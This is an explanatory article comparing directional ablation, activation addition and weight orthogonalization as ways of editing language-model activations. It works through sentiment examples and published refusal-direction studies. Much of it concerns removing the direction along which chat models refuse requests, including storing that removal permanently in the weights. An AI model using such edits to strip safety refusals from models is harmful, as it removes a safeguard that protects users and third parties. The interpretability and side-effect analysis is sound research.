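# Directional ablation, activation addition and weight orthogonalization compared

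## What the three interventions do to an activation

Directional ablation, activation addition and weight orthogonalization change a language model's behavior by editing its internal state. To predict the next word of a text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Considerable evidence suggests that some traits of a text (such as its sentiment, topic or language) correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Directional ablation removes a direction from the activations while the model runs. Activation addition shifts the activations along a direction by a fixed amount. Weight orthogonalization changes the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that the model no longer produces the direction at all. Researchers use these edits as an alternative to further training that takes less computation, and as experiments to find out which internal quantities a behavior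 depends on.

Papers often report that one of these methods does less harm than another. Such comparisons are harder to interpret than they look, because each of the three names covers several choices that can vary independently.

### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output on:

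x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

(The attention term also depends on the vectors of the earlier tokens.) The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every layer taking its input from it and adding its output back. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, which is useful to anyone who wants to edit the stream.

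The individual entries of the vector are not special. As Elhage and colleagues point out, if the whole space were rotated, and the matrices that interact with it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. This is a reason to look for directions instead of entries. A direction is a vector r̂ of length one. The projection of an activation x onto it, r̂ᵀx, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This number measures how much of x lies along r̂. Any activation is the sum of a part along the direction, r̂(r̂ᵀx), and a remainder perpendicular to it.

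Sentiment is a convenient example because it is harmless and well studied. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in the small open models GPT-2 and Pythia, using templated movie reviews with positive or negative adjectives. One method was to take the difference in means, which is the average activation over inputs with a trait minus the average over inputs without it. In this study, the contrast was between positive and negative words; other studies contrast a trait with its absence. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference-in-means vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction that a trained classifier found. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and a random direction scored 0.005.

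The direction also generalized to ordinary web text. Among the tokens with the most extreme projections, the sign of the projection matched GPT-4's positive or negative label 80% of the time, though a human checked those labels only briefly.

The orientation of a difference-in-means vector gives the line along which the two averages differ, and its length gives how far apart they are, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of the direction along which chat models decline requests. Ablation needs only the orientation, so it uses r̂, the vector divided by its length, whereas addition uses the length too.

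### The three formulas

Directional ablation replaces each activation by

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Directional ablation computes the activation's projection onto r̂, multiplies r̂ by that value, and subtracts the result from the activation. This makes the projection exactly zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every token in every layer, once before attention and once before the MLP.

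Activation addition is simpler:

x' = x + αv

Here v is a fixed vector and α is a number that sets the strength; a negative α subtracts the vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the technique under the name activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, took the difference, scaled it, and added it to the input of the same layer while the model continued some other text. This required only two prompts and no training. They liken the added vectors to "virtual bias terms"; a bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Arditi and colleagues use a difference-in-means vector computed over many inputs instead of one pair, and add it at one layer for all tokens.

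Weight orthogonalization edits a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream:

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Each column of W is a vector in the space of the stream, and the formula ablates r̂ from every column. Since r̂ᵀW' = r̂ᵀW − r̂ᵀW = 0, the edited matrix's output has no component along r̂ for any input. When the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, the edited model can be exactly equivalent to the original model under runtime ablation.

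### Two groups of inputs on one axis

As an example with invented numbers, suppose r̂ points toward positive sentiment. The trait inputs are enthusiastic reviews, whose projections onto r̂ average 10, and the neutral inputs are flat descriptive sentences, whose projections average 2. The difference-in-means vector is therefore 8r̂.

Ablation sends both groups to 0. The reviews move by 10, the flat sentences move by 2, and a sentence already at 0 would not move at all. Subtracting the difference-in-means vector instead shifts every sentence down by 8. The reviews go from 10 to 2, where the flat sentences used to be, so for the reviews this looks like an excellent edit. But the flat sentences go from 2 to −6. Tigges and colleagues found that neutral words lie between negative and positive ones on a sentiment axis, so this edit would make neutral text, such as a bus timetable, look negative.

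The formulas show why. Ablation subtracts r̂(r̂ᵀx), whose size is that of the input's projection onto r̂, while addition adds the same αv to every input. Ablation therefore does little where the direction is nearly absent. This is probably the main intuition behind the view that ablation is the gentler edit, but it depends on neutral inputs having projections near zero. If the flat sentences had projected at 50 and the reviews at 58, ablation would have moved the neutral inputs by 50 and subtraction by only 8.

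Activation addition adds the same vector for every input, but the effect on the output can differ. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses additive edits to study reasoning, notes that the effect depends on the activation the vector is added to and on what the remaining layers compute from the result.

Subtraction also preserves the gap between the two groups, whose averages are now 2 and −6, still 8 apart. Any part of a later layer that could tell an enthusiastic review from a flat sentence can still do so with a shifted threshold. Ablation makes the averages equal. Research on concept erasure, which predates activation addition for language models, has made the effect of this precise. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier (one that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries) can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean.

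The theorem also explains some of that literature's history. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) identified a gender subspace in word embeddings and reduced it while trying to keep the embeddings useful. *Null It Out* (2020) trained a classifier for the unwanted attribute, projected out the direction it used, and repeated the process with new classifiers, because a new classifier could often still recover the attribute after one round. In one experiment, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection based on the class means and got protection comparable to the iterative method's with 35 projections, while disturbing the rest of the space less.

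Removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two groups' means equal, but removing a classifier's direction may not, because that direction need not lie along the line between the means. *LEACE* also erases a concept from every layer of a language model in turn, which is similar to directional ablation. The guarantee of equal means holds only at the layer where the means were measured, so projecting the same direction out at other layers may leave the groups separable there.

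### Operation, coverage and storage

Three choices define an edit of this kind. The operation is what happens to the activation: removing a component, or adding a fixed vector. Coverage is the set of layers and tokens at which it happens. Storage is where the edit lives, in code that runs alongside the model or in the weights themselves. In their usual forms the methods line up like this:

| Method | Operation | Usual coverage | Storage |
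|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Remove | All layers, all tokens | Runtime |
| Activation addition | Add or subtract | One layer, all or some tokens | Runtime |
| Weight orthogonalization | Remove | All matrices that write to the stream, hence all layers and tokens | Weights |

Ablation and addition differ in two columns, and addition and orthogonalization differ in all three. If a study finds that orthogonalization harms a model less than subtraction does, the headline result is not enough to tell whether the cause is the operation, the coverage, the storage or some mixture.

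Ablation is usually repeated across layers and addition usually isn't, for good reasons. Ablating twice has the same effect as ablating once, so repeating the operation at every layer does little harm. Repeating it is also useful because an ablation at one layer zeroes the direction only in the sum so far, and later layers can write it back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which traces divergent response modes in language models, gives this as its reason for removing a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers. Additions accumulate because the stream carries each added vector forward, so adding v at each of 30 layers would leave up to 30 copies of it by the end. In the example, subtracting 8 twice would put the reviews at −6 and the flat sentences at −14.

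Researchers do depart from these habits, however. Tigges and colleagues varied only the coverage of ablation. They used movie reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions at all tokens changed the result by less than 1%. Chance accuracy with two labels is 50%, so the full ablation removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over chance, and ablating the commas alone removed nearly half as much. The researchers found these directions with a method that optimizes for causal effect on the output, which they concede may overfit. The exact sizes may therefore not carry over to a plain difference in means, but the effect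 of ablation clearly depends on coverage.

Papers also differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues added it at a subset of token positions, and Arditi and colleagues at all of them. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect such edits, adds it only at the final token of the prompt, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. That study also leaves each vector at its original length, so α = 1 changes the activation more for some concepts than for others. Two papers that both report "activation addition at strength 1" may therefore have made quite different edits.

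Whether an intervention is stored in the model's parameters or applied by code at runtime is also independent of its other properties. For example, Arditi and colleagues observe that subtracting the vector from the bias term of the preceding MLP makes a subtraction permanent.

Where an edit is stored does change how one undoes it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists reversibility among the criteria for judging any method of adapting a model. A runtime edit ends when the extra code stops running. An edit in the weights is in every copy of the edited model file, and later training can alter it. An edit's persistence is how far the edit and its effect survive through later layers, later tokens or later training.

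### What adding and removing can establish

Adding a direction where it was missing tests whether it is sufficient to make a behavior appear, while removing it where it was present tests whether it is necessary for the behavior to continue. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) presents both tests together and extends them from one direction to a subspace of several.

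Tigges and colleagues tested sufficiency for sentiment by starting GPT-2-style completions from a very positive movie review and adding increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. The researchers were wary of relying on this result alone, because a large enough addition moves activations into regions that never occur in normal use. They trusted it mainly because it agreed with their other experiments.

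Researchers developed the necessity test because probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can detect a property that the model itself never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still warns against inferring too much from the mere presence of information in a network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed deleting the property and checking whether the model's predictions get worse, and found that a high probe score did not predict whether they would. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) restates the test with two checks that are easy to skip: deleting the property must hurt performance more than removing an equal amount of random information, and putting the property back should restore most of the performance.

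*From Behavior to Mechanism* compares ablating a fitted direction with ablating a random one as a control. Without ablation, the behavior, which the paper calls derailing, occurred in 21 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 23 of 50 in the other. Ablating the fitted direction reduced these counts to 9 and 5, while ablating a random direction gave 19 and 23. The fitted direction therefore matters, but something else also contributes, since some derailing remains.

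*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, limits the claims from the two tests to necessity "on a distribution" and sufficiency "in a context". With different inputs, another feature might compensate for the missing one, and an added vector may produce the behavior by skipping the computation that normally leads to it.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) goes further and argues that removing a single direction does not test necessity at all. If a newly trained probe can still find the trait afterward, the edit did not remove it, so a behavior that persists does not show that the trait was unnecessary. The paper instead keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, deletes all of them inside the running model, and compares the result with deleting a random subspace of the same size. In its experiments, this reversed the conclusion drawn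 from single-direction ablation. However, the method can remove most of a layer. In some cases it reached its cap of 100 directions in a layer only 128 wide, and deleting 100 random directions from such a layer also wrecks it.

The objection seems to apply mainly when ablation fails to stop a behavior, since that result shows little. If ablating a direction stops the behavior and ablating a random direction does not, the direction contributed to the behavior on those inputs, even if "necessary" is too strong a word. In the standard set-up, the sufficiency test changes activations at one layer and the necessity test changes them at every layer, so a direction may pass one test and fail the other because of that difference.

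### Measures of damage

A side effect is any change in behavior or capability other than the intended one. Researchers measure side effects in several ways, most commonly with cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p over a real text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of that average and is easier to picture. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

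KL divergence measures how much the edited model's predictions differ from the original model's. At a given position, let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q the edited model's. The divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. It doesn't require a correct next token to compare against, and it detects shifts in probability among tokens that the loss may miss.

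Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a standard test such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) or GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). It is cruder than KL divergence but closer to what users care about. An edit can change many probabilities without changing the top answer, so a benchmark score can stay the same even when the KL divergence is well above zero.

Arditi and colleagues use all of these measures except perplexity, and say that each of their measures of coherence is flawed in some way. Loss, for example, depends on the text. Some chat models have high loss on any text that lacks the formatting they saw in training, and others on text unlike their own output, so the researchers measured loss on web text, on formatted instructions with answers, and on completions written by the unedited model. Norm disruption, a change in the length of the activation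 vector, is a property of the activation and only a possible cause of side effects.

An edit is cleaner when it achieves more of the intended change relative to its side effects. Turner and colleagues used activation addition to reduce toxicity in two models. On OPT, an older model from Meta, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, about 16%, while their perplexity-based measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8, or 55%. On Llama 3, toxicity fell only 5%, from 0.114 to 0.108, but disfluency rose just 6%, from 6.3 to 6.7. The edit reduced toxicity more on OPT but, by this rough comparison, was cleaner on Llama 3.

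The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of measure. In the sentiment example, the two edits differ most on the flat sentences, which end at 0 after ablation and at −6 after subtraction. The enthusiastic reviews end at 0 and 2, so someone who tested only those might reasonably call the edits equivalent.

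## Removing versus subtracting one direction in thirteen chat models

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues tried both removing and subtracting a direction for the same behavior in the same models, and also stored the removal in the weights. Their measurements let us check whether removing a direction does less harm than subtracting it. They used thirteen open chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (learned weights). The models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

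The behavior tested was refusal, with requests that a chat model should decline as the trait inputs and ordinary instructions as the neutral inputs. Removal and subtraction suppressed refusal about equally well, so the comparison depends on how much each one damages the model.

### Loss on three kinds of text

The researchers measured each model's loss with no edit, with the direction removed, and with it subtracted. They did this on the Pile (a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text), Alpaca (a set of instructions with answers from an older language model), and the unedited model's own completions.

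On its own completions, Llama-3 8B had a loss of 0.195 without any edit, 0.213 after removing the direction and 0.441 after subtracting it. Removal raised the loss by 0.018, about a fourteenth of the 0.246 increase from subtraction. The corresponding perplexities are 1.22, 1.24 and 1.55. The model assigned the tokens it had originally written a geometric mean probability of about 82% before the edit, 81% after removal and 64% after subtraction.

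A model's own completions are probably the most informative of the three texts. If they are random samples from the unedited model, the expected rise in loss is exactly the KL divergence between the original predictions p and the edited predictions q: the average of −log q minus the average of −log p, taken under p, is the sum of p log(p/q). An edit can then only raise the loss, on average, and the size of the rise measures how far the model has moved from its former self. (If the model always picks its most likely token instead of sampling, the link is looser.)

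Subtraction gave a higher loss than removal in all thirteen models on both this text and the Pile. On Alpaca, subtraction gave the lower loss in four models.

The four exceptions are weaker evidence for subtraction than they appear, because loss on text the model didn't write can fall even when an edit makes the model worse. Suppose a chat model gives 98% probability to opening an answer in its usual way and 1% to the word that opens the Alpaca answer. An edit that spreads the probability more evenly and raises that 1% to 5% cuts the loss on the word from 4.6 to 3.0, even though it moves the model further from its original behavior. It is unknown whether this happened in the four models, but because it could have, the Alpaca column can't outweigh the other two.

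The results favored removal in all thirteen models both times, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the same procedure produced all of these results, so any bias toward removal in that procedure would have affected every model.

### Benchmark scores

Arditi and colleagues also gave the models several standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K, ARC (school science questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Removing the direction changed most scores very little, but some scores for Qwen 7B and, to a lesser extent, Yi 34B changed more than sampling error would explain.

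Accuracy on TruthfulQA, by contrast, fell in every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. This test asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The fall is hard to dismiss because it occurred in every model. A fall of 1.0 point in one model would mean little on its own, since a single score on 817 questions has a standard error of nearly two points.

The researchers point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a chat model is often close to refusing. If so, some of its questions partly trigger the refusal behavior that the edit targets, and changed answers to them are partly an intended effect. How much of the fall in the TruthfulQA score counts as a side effect depends on how narrowly one defines that behavior.

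There is some evidence that the fall isn't simply a consequence of suppressing refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the test in seven mostly newer models. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then trained a different direction for each model, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Ablating that direction suppressed refusal comparably well but lowered accuracy by only 1.8 to 4.4 points, about 40% less on average. The fall shrank from 8.0 points to 4.4 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 3.0 to 2.7 in Qwen2.5 3B. Both runs used the same operation and coverage, so a good part of the harm came from the particular direction ablated.

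Flat scores on MMLU and GSM8K also don't rule out damage to other abilities. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models on refusal, bias and hallucination, and each time measured the side effects across the rest of a set of 18 datasets. Steering refusal often lowered accuracy on short ethical dilemmas, by up to 26%, and the 2024 battery has no test for this. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which adds and subtracts vectors for persona traits, reports that the coherence of a model's text can collapse in a way that knowledge and fluency scores don't predict.

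A more basic problem with using the 2024 benchmark scores to compare the two operations is that every edited model in that table is orthogonalized. Arditi and colleagues didn't report benchmark accuracy after subtraction. The scores presumably carry over to runtime ablation, since the same paper proves it equivalent to orthogonalization. They are decent evidence that removal does little harm to arithmetic or general knowledge, but no evidence that subtraction does more harm.

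### Why subtraction might do more harm

The researchers explain the loss figures geometrically. As in the sentiment example, subtraction moves the activations of neutral inputs past their usual position, into a region where activations rarely lie in normal use. The later layers were trained on the usual range of activations, so their output in this region is hard to predict. Ablation avoids this problem if the neutral inputs have small projections onto the direction.

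The account can be put in numbers. Let m be the average projection of neutral inputs onto the direction, and d the gap between the trait average and the neutral average. Ablation moves a typical neutral input by |m|. Subtraction at strength α moves it by αd. The two are equal when

α = |m| / d

In the sentiment example, m was 2 and d was 8, so subtraction at a quarter of full strength would have moved the flat sentences as far as ablation did. At lower strengths, subtraction would have moved them less. On the geometric account, therefore, removal disturbs neutral inputs less than subtraction only when the subtraction is strong relative to those inputs' projections, which in some models are far from zero.

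*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of how single neurons take part in several concepts at once, offers indirect support. In a preliminary experiment, it compared ordinary activation steering with a gated version that changed a component of the activation only if that component's value fell in the range typical of the target concept. Ordinary steering hit the target precisely but raised perplexity substantially. The gated version had a similar effect on the target with much lower perplexity. We would expect this if most of the damage comes from steering activations in which the trait is absent. But the gate works on individual components rather than whole inputs, so the result matches the geometric account only loosely.

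The account also has to assume that the words of an ordinary web page, too, have small projections onto the direction. This may well be true, but the higher loss on the Pile doesn't establish it. The assumption is needed because the direction comes from activations at the end of an instruction, where the model is about to start its answer, while both edits apply at every token and the loss is averaged over all the tokens of a text.

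### Other differences between the two edits

The two edits in the 2024 study also differed in other ways that could have affected the result, so these findings don't establish that ablation is the more precise operation.

Removal did less damage than subtraction, even though it was applied at every layer and subtraction at only one. This difference in coverage doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for removal, because intervening at more layers need not do more harm.

 

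A subtraction at a single layer has to be large enough to survive what later layers write back, whereas removal at every layer can take out a little at a time. Spreading the subtraction over many layers in small doses might do less damage than one large dose, but nobody tested this. Removal at a single layer can also be damaging. When *Neurons Speak in Ranges* ablated a direction at layer 14 only, the edit wiped out the other classes along with the target class, and perplexity became very high. It is therefore unclear which way the difference in layer coverage biases the comparison.

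The strength of the subtraction matters at least as much. Arditi and colleagues fixed it at one full difference-in-means vector, which is a reasonable default, but half the vector might have suppressed refusal as well and done less damage. The two edits suppressed refusal about equally, but that doesn't rule this out. Once an edit has suppressed nearly all of a behavior, extra strength can't suppress much more of it but can still do further damage.

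The study tested only α = 1, and the ranking of the two edits could plausibly change with α. KL divergence is zero with no edit and can't be negative, so for small edits it grows with the square of the edit's size. As a rough calculation, if this held up to a full vector and the rise in loss on the model's own text is treated as a KL divergence, subtracting half the vector from Llama-3 8B would raise the loss by about 0.06 instead of 0.246. Subtracting a quarter would raise it by about 0.015, slightly less than removal did. These figures are not predictions, because the approximation probably fails well before a full vector, and subtracting a quarter of the vector may not suppress refusal at all.

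Later work on side effects varies the strength for this reason. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods of controlling a model on two sizes of Gemma 2, varying the strength wherever a method allowed it. The intended effect and the side effects generally rose together, so they plot one against the other for each method and compare the curves. Two methods with nearly the same curve can look very different when each is tested at only one strength. No activation method beat a well-written prompt, because any that had a stronger effect also had larger side effects. They did not test plain directional ablation, which has no strength to vary and would appear as a single point. The fair comparison is with a subtraction just strong enough to have the same effect.

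*Steering at the Source* suggests the shape of such a curve for subtraction. In Qwen2.5-7B, coherence began to degrade once the researchers suppressed a trait beyond a certain strength. When they amplified a trait, coherence degraded at smaller strengths and fell more steeply. Subtraction may thus be fairly harmless up to some strength and harmful beyond it, and whether one full vector exceeds that strength could differ from model to model.

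The choice of direction also favored removal. For each model, the researchers picked one direction from many candidates. They rejected candidates whose ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much, but applied no such check to subtraction. In a footnote to their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they say they chose the direction only for how well it worked when ablated.

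A direction can pass the check because harmless instructions have small projections onto it, or because the later layers make little use of it on those inputs. Small projections help removal but not subtraction. The geometric account's premise that neutral inputs lie near zero may therefore hold in these models partly because the researchers selected directions whose removal had little effect on harmless instructions.

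The check also seems to have mattered. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, particularly in the Qwen2.5 family, ablating most of the candidate difference-in-means directions caused side effects that were too large. Ablating a randomly chosen candidate in one of those models would probably have made the method look imprecise.

Siu and colleagues deal with two of these problems. They search over layers and strengths for the additive methods, and for both additive and removal methods they discard any setting that shifts predictions on ordinary instructions beyond a fixed KL limit. But their standard removal still covers all layers, while most of their additions cover one. The methods also obtain their directions in different ways. One, for instance, uses contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions, and another uses the axis along which the activations vary most. The suite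 does include a single-layer form of removal, although it moves activations toward the neutral average instead of to zero. This method and all-layer ablation were consistently among the most effective for refusal and bias, so removal doesn't always need every layer to have a strong effect. The researchers call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about why a given method has its side effects.

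### Both operations on the same subspaces

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, from October 2026, applies both operations to the same subspaces, of up to five directions. Addition pushes the activation along each direction, with a separate strength for each, while removal deletes the whole part of the activation that lies in the subspace. The researchers extracted the subspaces in three ways, one of which gives the ordinary difference in means when there is only one direction. An answer counts as a success only if the behavior changes as intended and the text is still coherent.

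The three comparisons differ as follows:

| Study | Removal at | Addition at | Strength of addition | Check on disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | All layers | One layer | One full difference vector | Removal only |
| Siu and colleagues | All layers, or one layer in a variant that does not aim at zero | Mostly one layer | Chosen by search | Both operations |
| *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* | Middle third of the layers | Layer chosen by search | Chosen by search | Incoherent answers count as failures for both |

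The study separates two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One is the refusal that safety training produces, which the 2024 study examined. A single direction was enough for this kind. Adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, removing it suppressed refusal, and using more directions improved neither result much. In Qwen2.5-3B, more directions made removal worse. Deleting three or five began to damage coherence, although five is a tiny share of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions.

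The other kind is refusal on instruction, where the prompt tells the model to decline every request, even harmless ones. Even five directions didn't control this kind reliably. In Llama-3.1-8B, removal remained ineffective in all four situations the researchers tried. In Qwen2.5-3B, it changed the behavior but also made many answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that the subspace they extracted for this kind of refusal overlaps with representations the model needs for other things.

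Removal looks selective in one respect. Deleting the subspace for safety-trained refusal had little effect on refusal by instruction, so the models could still decline. In the same two models, though, deleting a subspace from the same layers could also be ineffective or destructive, depending on the subspace.

The study is a limited comparison of the operations because it never tests removal and subtraction on the same task. It uses addition to induce refusal and removal to suppress it, on different inputs. The researchers tuned the layer and strength of the additions on separate validation data but left removal at its default layers, and similar tuning might eliminate some of removal's failures. Each test set has only 50 prompts, with three sampled answers to each.

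The measure of damage is also coarse. A language model judges coherence, with instructions to accept answers that are wrong, incomplete or badly reasoned as long as they are understandable and relevant. This test detects when a model starts repeating itself or producing fragments, but it would almost certainly miss a change as small as the one from 0.195 to 0.213 in Llama-3 8B, and might well miss the rise to 0.441.

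## When a runtime edit can be moved into the weights

The loss figures that Arditi and colleagues report for removal come from models with orthogonalized weights, whereas subtraction is ordinarily a runtime edit. Their comparison may therefore also reflect the difference between editing weights and editing at runtime. That difference matters to side effects only if the same edit has different effects in the two places, and for directional ablation, algebra can show whether it does.

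Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that runtime edits fit badly with optimized inference software, which is typically built for a fixed sequence of computations. A model with edited weights runs in ordinary software without added overhead.

### Why full ablation and full orthogonalization are the same edit

Suppose a block (attention or MLP) computes an internal vector t and writes Wt to the residual stream, where W is its output matrix. Let P = I − r̂r̂ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, so that Px is x without its component along r̂. Removing that component from the block's output at runtime gives P(Wt). Because matrix multiplication is associative, this always equals (PW)t, which is what the block would write if W had been replaced in advance with the orthogonalized matrix W' = PW.

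Directional ablation does more than this, because it projects the whole running total, including whatever earlier blocks wrote. Let x be the stream just before the write, and b the block's output bias if it has one. Under runtime ablation, the stream after the write is

P(x + Wt + b) = Px + PWt + Pb

In the model with edited weights, it is

x + PWt + Pb

The two differ only in the first term, by r̂(r̂ᵀx), which is zero exactly when x has no component along r̂. The proof therefore depends on one assumption, that nothing lay along the direction before the write. Arditi and colleagues secure this by supposing that ablation also followed every earlier write. The rest is an induction:

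1. The stream starts empty. The embedding writes first, and both models then hold the token's embedding without its component along r̂.
2. Suppose that before some later write both models hold the same vector at every token, with nothing along r̂. The next block reads identical inputs, so it computes the same t. This includes attention to earlier tokens and any normalization the block applies to its input.
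3. Since the assumption holds, the two formulas give the same stream after the write, again with nothing along r̂.
4. The argument repeats up to the last MLP. The final vectors agree, so the probabilities for the next token agree too.

The edit does not need to be small. A projection carries over to the weights exactly, whether it removes half a unit or 50 units.

The proof also shows which parameters to edit. Arditi and colleagues list the embedding matrix, the positional embedding matrix (in models that have one), the attention and MLP output matrices, and any output biases. The biases are easy to forget, but an unedited one adds a fixed amount back along r̂ at every token, which amounts to a small unintended activation addition.

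To match weight orthogonalization, runtime directional ablation needs a projection after the last MLP as well as before each attention layer and each MLP. The earlier projections miss the last MLP's output because no later block reads it.

If a model reuses its embedding matrix to turn the final vector into probabilities, editing that matrix can also affect this last step, which runtime ablation does not change.

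### What partial coverage leaves behind

As an example, treat each layer as a single write. Say the embedding writes 3 along r̂, layer 1 writes 4 and layer 2 writes 5, and hold these amounts fixed whatever the layers read. The stream's projection onto r̂ then develops as follows:

| Edit | After the embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Runtime projection after layer 1 only | 3 | 0 | 5 |
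| Orthogonalizing layer 1 only | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Runtime projection after every write | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonalizing everything that writes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the embedding writes a component of 3 along the direction, layer 1 adds 4, and layer 2 adds 5. A runtime projection after layer 1 removes both the 3 and the 4, and layer 2 then adds its 5. Orthogonalizing layer 1 prevents only the 4. The embedding's 3 remains because the skip connection carries it past layer 1 unchanged, and that connection has no matrix to edit.

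Orthogonalizing the embedding and layer 1 together would also leave 5 at the end, but it would still differ from the runtime projection. Layer 1 reads a stream with 3 along r̂ under the runtime projection and 0 under the weight edit. A real layer's output depends on its input, so the two models would probably diverge from layer 1 onward. With full coverage, they don't diverge because every block reads the same input in both versions.

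The equality also depends on removing the component completely. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use a graded form of orthogonalization, W' = W − a·r̂r̂ᵀW, where setting a between 0 and 1 weakens a trait. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the trait.

With a = ½, the three writes become 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which total 6. Halving the whole stream's component at runtime after every write halves the older contributions repeatedly, so the projection is 1.5 after the first write, 2.75 after the second and about 3.9 after the third. For amplification with a = 1, the weight edit gives 24 and the repeated runtime edit gives 50. Complete removal gives the same result either way, because repeating the projection doesn't change a component that is already zero.

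The graded weight edit can be reproduced exactly at runtime by scaling each block's output before it joins the stream. Glass and colleagues derive their formula this way, from the output of a single matrix. Even this milder edit can be too strong. When they amplified a direction for brief answers, setting a = 1 at every layer produced degenerate text in preliminary tests, so they tuned the strength of each layer separately.

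### Changing directions and learned gains

Some methods use a different direction at each layer, and then the proof's assumption fails even if the edit covers every layer. In a two-dimensional stream, for example, layer 1 might use the direction (1, 0) and layer 2 might use (0.6, 0.8). After the removal at layer 1, the stream might be (0, 5), which has no component along the first direction and a component of 4 along the second. Runtime ablation at layer 2 removes that 4 and anything layer 2 writes in the same direction. Orthogonalizing layer 2's matrices leaves the 4 in place, because earlier parts of the model wrote it. Orthogonalizing every matrix against both directions would remove it, but would also remove more than the runtime edit did.

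The second problem arises in models that normalize a block's output and multiply each entry by a learned gain before adding it to the stream, as Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do. A vector perpendicular to r̂ before this step may not be perpendicular afterward. For example, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an orthogonalized matrix might output (8, −6), whose projection onto r̂ is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. Gains of 2 and 1 turn this into (16, −6), whose projection is 9.6 − 4.8 = 4.8.

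If the gains were the only complication, the weight edit could correct for them. Let D be the diagonal matrix of gains, all nonzero. Replacing W with D⁻¹PDW would make the output after the gains equal PDWt, which is exactly what a runtime projection would leave. But the normalization also divides by the size of the block's output, which the edit has changed, so the result has the right direction but a somewhat different length. A runtime projection placed after the gains avoids this problem.

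### Whether an addition can go into the weights

Activation addition can be moved into a bias term but not into a weight matrix. Glass and colleagues' statement that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights" is therefore consistent with Arditi and colleagues' note that one can subtract the vector from a bias term.

Changing a weight matrix by ΔW changes its output for an input t by ΔW·t. This change scales with t and is zero when t is zero, so no ΔW can add the same vector αv for every input. Replacing the bias b with b + αv does add αv to every output. An addition at the start of a layer can therefore be reproduced by adding αv to the output bias of the MLP just before it, because that MLP makes the last write to the stream before the layer reads it. The bias edit matches the runtime addition even if the stream already has a component along v, because an addition leaves the skip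 path unchanged.

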